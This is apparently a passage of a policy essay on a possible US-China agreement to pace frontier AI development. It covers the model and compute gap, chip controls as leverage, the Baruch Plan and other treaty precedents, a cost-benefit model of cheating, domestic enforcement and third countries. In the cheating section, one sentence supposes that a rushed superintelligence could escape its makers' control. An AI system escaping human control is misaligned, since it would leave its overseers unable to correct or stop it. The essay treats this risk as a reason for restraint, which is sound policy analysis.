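In December 2026 the gap was small by most measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with published weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

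The true gap may be larger than either estimate, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese laboratories were also starting to keep their best models private, which would make the gap smaller. Still, neither estimate is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for.

If democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, as Amodei argues, a three-month lead would allow only a short slowdown. A single 90-day waiting period could use up the whole lead if it delayed American models by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay are about that long. A small lead therefore makes Chinese participation more valuable to Washington and gives Beijing less reason to accept second place.

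The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study cited in the paper estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to smuggling, other loopholes and the distillation of American models. If distillation is a large part of the reason, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories would have no better model to learn from. That would weaken the common argument that China would overtake the United States. But nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese progress depends on American models, and a laboratory three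 months behind can presumably do a good deal by itself.

### The problem of second place

In March 2025, after DeepSeek had matched recent American reasoning models, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational response for the United States was to collaborate with China. They took a tougher position in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), arguing that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

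Washington's most obvious way to slow a rival is its control over chips, and a threat to use it could make Beijing more willing to accept a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think they have a 30% chance of overtaking the United States without a deal, and none if a deal freezes the present order. By accepting the deal, they would give up 30 percentage points in return for safer AI. If tighter chip controls cut their chance without a deal to 5%, they would give up only 5 points.

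Beijing would do better still if a deal relaxed the chip controls. If the deal left it with a 15% chance, it would gain 10 points by signing, before counting any benefit to safety. But the controls give Beijing a reason to sign only if Washington is willing to relax them in return. Amodei's plan keeps them whether or not China cooperates, so safety is Beijing's only reason to sign. Relaxing them would make the United States more likely to lose its lead, which the plan is meant to prevent.

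A cap on new data centres raises the same question of relative position. Suppose American AI data centres draw 11 gigawatts and Chinese ones draw 1, with equally efficient chips. If each country could add 2 gigawatts, the United States would go from having 11 times China's capacity to about 4 times. If each could expand by 10%, it would still have 11 times as much. Either rule would set the same limit for both countries, but negotiators would probably fight over whether to set it in gigawatts or as a percentage.

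States have accepted second place before, though not permanently. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that its negotiators would settle for that ratio. Japan had good reason to settle, because without a treaty the United States could have outbuilt it by much more. But Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. This supports Goldstein and Salib's position that a worse alternative can make an unequal deal acceptable for some years, but that the weaker party may leave once it expects to do better alone.

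The threat of throttling also has practical problems, one of which is that China may soon stop needing American chips, or may decide to act as if it didn't need them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China's plan to build its own supply chain long predates the American restrictions. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, though he thought China's own chip industry was "many years behind". *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop AI, because they deepen the dependence that drives its efforts. The Huawei figures suggest that the controls still hurt China, but each use of the threat weakens it by pushing China to become more independent.

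Washington has also given up some of this leverage already. Trump allowed more chip sales in December 2025, apparently without getting anything in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear that China would disrupt trade. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved the other way, restricting chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies might rent. An alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive had also emboldened members of Congress who want stricter controls. Beijing would have trouble telling which of these restrictions a safety agreement could remove.

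Thorbecke disagrees with this approach. She wants the safety talks kept separate from the economic contest and argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips. She thinks the talks should teach each side enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. This is sensible advice for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, because both governments benefit from these immediately. It is less convincing for pacing, because a government that thinks it can win the race needs some reason to slow down. But if Beijing already fears losing control of its own models, a threat over chips could persuade it that safety was a pretext.

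### The Baruch Plan

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. The plan proposed an international authority that would introduce its controls in stages, and the United States would hand over its bombs only near the end. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months, then discuss controls. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

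The Baruch and Gromyko plans put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders, and each order asked one side to take all the early risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme, which did exist. Even if both countries had kept every promise, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, which Soviet scientists had not yet done.

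Anthropic's proposed sequence also puts the leader's security first, since the United States would build a long lead and then negotiate from it. In one respect this offers China less than Baruch offered Stalin, because the 1946 plan would eventually have left neither country with the bomb, whereas Amodei proposes to keep the chip controls. But the balance of power is very different now. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after Hiroshima and had nothing to fear from a Soviet bomb in 1946. With a three-month lead, it has much less to protect by holding out, and China already has models that might cause an accident.

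The two countries could reduce the problem of who goes first by taking small steps at the same time. Each might declare ten data centres on one day, let inspectors visit two of them the next month, and then declare ten more. If either government stopped, the other would have revealed only slightly more than it had learned. Such exchanges cannot make up for a difference in knowledge between the two sides, but China's laboratories start from a much stronger position than Soviet physicists did.

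### When cheating pays

A government that has signed a deal might still break it. A simple test for whether it will comply is

p × P > (1 − p) × G,

where p is the chance that the other side detects a violation in time, P is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating undetected. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, G ÷ (G + P).

In the earlier example, inspectors had a 44% chance of finding a secret four-month project early enough to respond. With a penalty of 60, the expected penalty is 0.44 × 60 = 26.4. If the project offered a modest commercial lead worth 20, the expected gain would be 0.56 × 20 = 11.2, which is less than the expected penalty, so the government would comply.

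| What the government expects to gain | Value | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Does 44% deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest commercial lead | 20 | 25% | Yes |
| A large military advantage | 180 | 75% | No |
| A decisive and lasting advantage | 1,000 | 94% | No |

To deter a government that expected a decisive advantage, the other side would have to find 94% of such projects in time or raise the penalty to almost 1,300. Neither looks feasible. Deterrence is harder than the last row shows, because a country with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore any penalty imposed after it succeeded.

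Fear has a similar effect to ambition. In summarizing the case for sabotage, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes great powers that fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. A government with that fear would include in G the disaster it avoids by building superintelligence first. It might then cheat only because it expected the other side to cheat, even if it had no wish to dominate.

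The penalty also has to be believable. If the other government were only 40% likely to impose it after detecting the modest violation, the expected penalty would fall from 26.4 to about 10.6, slightly less than the expected gain. False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a country that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. In the first row of the table, the test would fail if inspectors wrongly accused a compliant government more than about a quarter of the time.

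This test treats a government as one calculating person and leaves out reputation, habit and disagreement among officials, all of which may improve compliance. It also leaves out the danger of the secret model. If both leaderships believed that a rushed superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, G could be negative and neither would want to cheat. If Chinese and American experts could both check the published evidence about this risk, that evidence might then improve compliance more than any feasible penalty.

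### Penalties someone would actually impose

The mildest response to a suspected breach is to suspend some cooperation, such as data exchanges or visits. Suspension is quick and easy to reverse, but it deprives the other side of information when it most needs it. The United States and Russia both lost information this way when data exchanges under New START ended.

Reciprocal withdrawal needs less preparation than any other penalty, since either government can resume whatever it had stopped. It deters a country that values the other's restraint, but it is weak against one that wants to win a race, because the country that cheated already has a head start when the other resumes. It also takes time to work, because a laboratory that has moved its staff and chips to other tasks can't restart a large training run overnight. The company also can't recover the time it has already spent observing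 a waiting period.

Trade penalties have to be large to matter. According to BigGo Finance, the two countries are discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side. If one country responded to a violation by raising tariffs on all those goods by 20 percentage points, the extra duty would be at most $6 billion a year, which is small compared with the more than $400 billion going into AI data centres. A broader trade war would cost far more, but it would also hurt the country that started it.

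Recent experience suggests that both governments would hesitate to penalize a violation. In an October 2025 truce, each backed away from trade measures that could hurt the other. China paused its widest controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington withdrew a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of companies already on its restricted list. The truce expires in January 2027, so a penalty for an AI violation would get mixed up with whatever the two sides were then arguing about.

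Chip penalties fit the violation better because they slow the activity that the agreement limits. But only Washington can use them. Beijing has no comparable way to slow American laboratories, except perhaps by withholding minerals that their suppliers need. Chip penalties also work only if China is buying the chips. If an agreement first restored access and China came to depend on it, the threat of losing it again would be a stronger deterrent, but that threat would also make Chinese planners reluctant to become dependent.

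Governments could agree on automatic penalties in advance so that they wouldn't have to negotiate them after a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" provision, under which United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a party reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore use its veto to protect the violator, as Baruch had wanted in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. A US-China version could restore tariffs or chip restrictions a fixed period after a reported breach unless both governments agreed otherwise. Officials in each country would still have to collect the tariffs and refuse the export licences.

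### Binding the companies

An American president can make an international commitment in several ways, and the choice affects how much Beijing should rely on it. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved New START in December 2010 with 71 votes, but in 1999 it rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban, which the United States still has not ratified. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the first limits on Soviet and American missiles in 1972. The president can also sign an executive agreement alone or make a purely political commitment. The September texts on AI are closest to a political commitment.

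The president may not be able to agree to some limits without Congress. A 1961 law bars the government from committing the United States to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except by treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but a limit covering the Pentagon's own AI systems would be more likely to fall under the law than one covering only chatbots.

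A commitment by the president alone is the fastest to make and the easiest to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Ratification would not necessarily prevent withdrawal, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved. A domestic law that sets duties for companies would probably be the more durable part of a deal, because a later president could not repeal it alone.

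Inspections also require such a law, because a company can end voluntary access at any time. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refused to let inspectors in. An AI law would need a similar procedure, fast enough that nobody could delete the logs while a judge considered the warrant. It would also have to protect trade secrets well enough to survive the lawsuits that companies would presumably bring. The California bill and Amodei's proposed federal legislation could create useful powers over companies, but a US state cannot make a treaty with China.

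Beijing can instruct companies more easily than Washington can, so it would have reason to doubt whether Washington could make American companies comply. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese government has signalled it will force customers to keep using Huawei's chips, even though many would like American ones. A government that can choose its companies' chips can probably make them observe a waiting period too. But the same authority would let Beijing order a company to cheat and forbid the employees to report it, so Washington would have reason to doubt whether Chinese companies could refuse such an order.

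According to ABC News, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that the two leaders need only make political space by acknowledging the risks. That would be enough for more talks and perhaps for parallel domestic rules. Without signing anything, each government could require its own companies to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and publish the evidence. Parallel rules avoid a Senate vote and a dispute over treaty wording. But they give neither country a right to inspect the other, so they would work better for limits a government wants for its own safety than for limits it would keep only if its rival did.

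### Third countries

A deal between the United States and China would have to cover chips and companies elsewhere, or other developers would eventually catch up. Chinese and American companies could also move their work abroad by renting chips in a country that had not signed.

Washington is already trying to control such renting, but its aim is to keep computing power from China and other adversaries. Under the November rule that Business Standard describes, advanced American chips for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need a US licence. The same licences could help enforce a joint agreement if they required every customer to register its chips and accept inspectors. Beijing is unlikely to help enforce the current rule, however, because it targets China.

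The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a more cooperative precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. The two rivals cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Their rules made proliferation slower and more expensive, but Pakistan still acquired nuclear weapons through smuggling and its own work.

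A similar group for AI chips would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the machines that produce them. Taiwan's membership would be awkward, because Beijing claims the island and objects to treating its authorities as a government. The members could limit chip sales to countries that kept a register and let inspectors check it. They would have much less influence over a country that already had enough chips, and none over one running a copied model on a few chips.

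Countries outside the agreement might well see it as two powers protecting their own position. China wants its cheaper open-weight models used worldwide, and a ban on publishing more capable ones would keep future versions from hospitals, universities and companies that cannot afford American services. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar complaint by promising members without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could promise outside countries access to approved models at a fair price and a share in the inspectorate, and it would be more convincing if Washington and Beijing accepted the same inspections.
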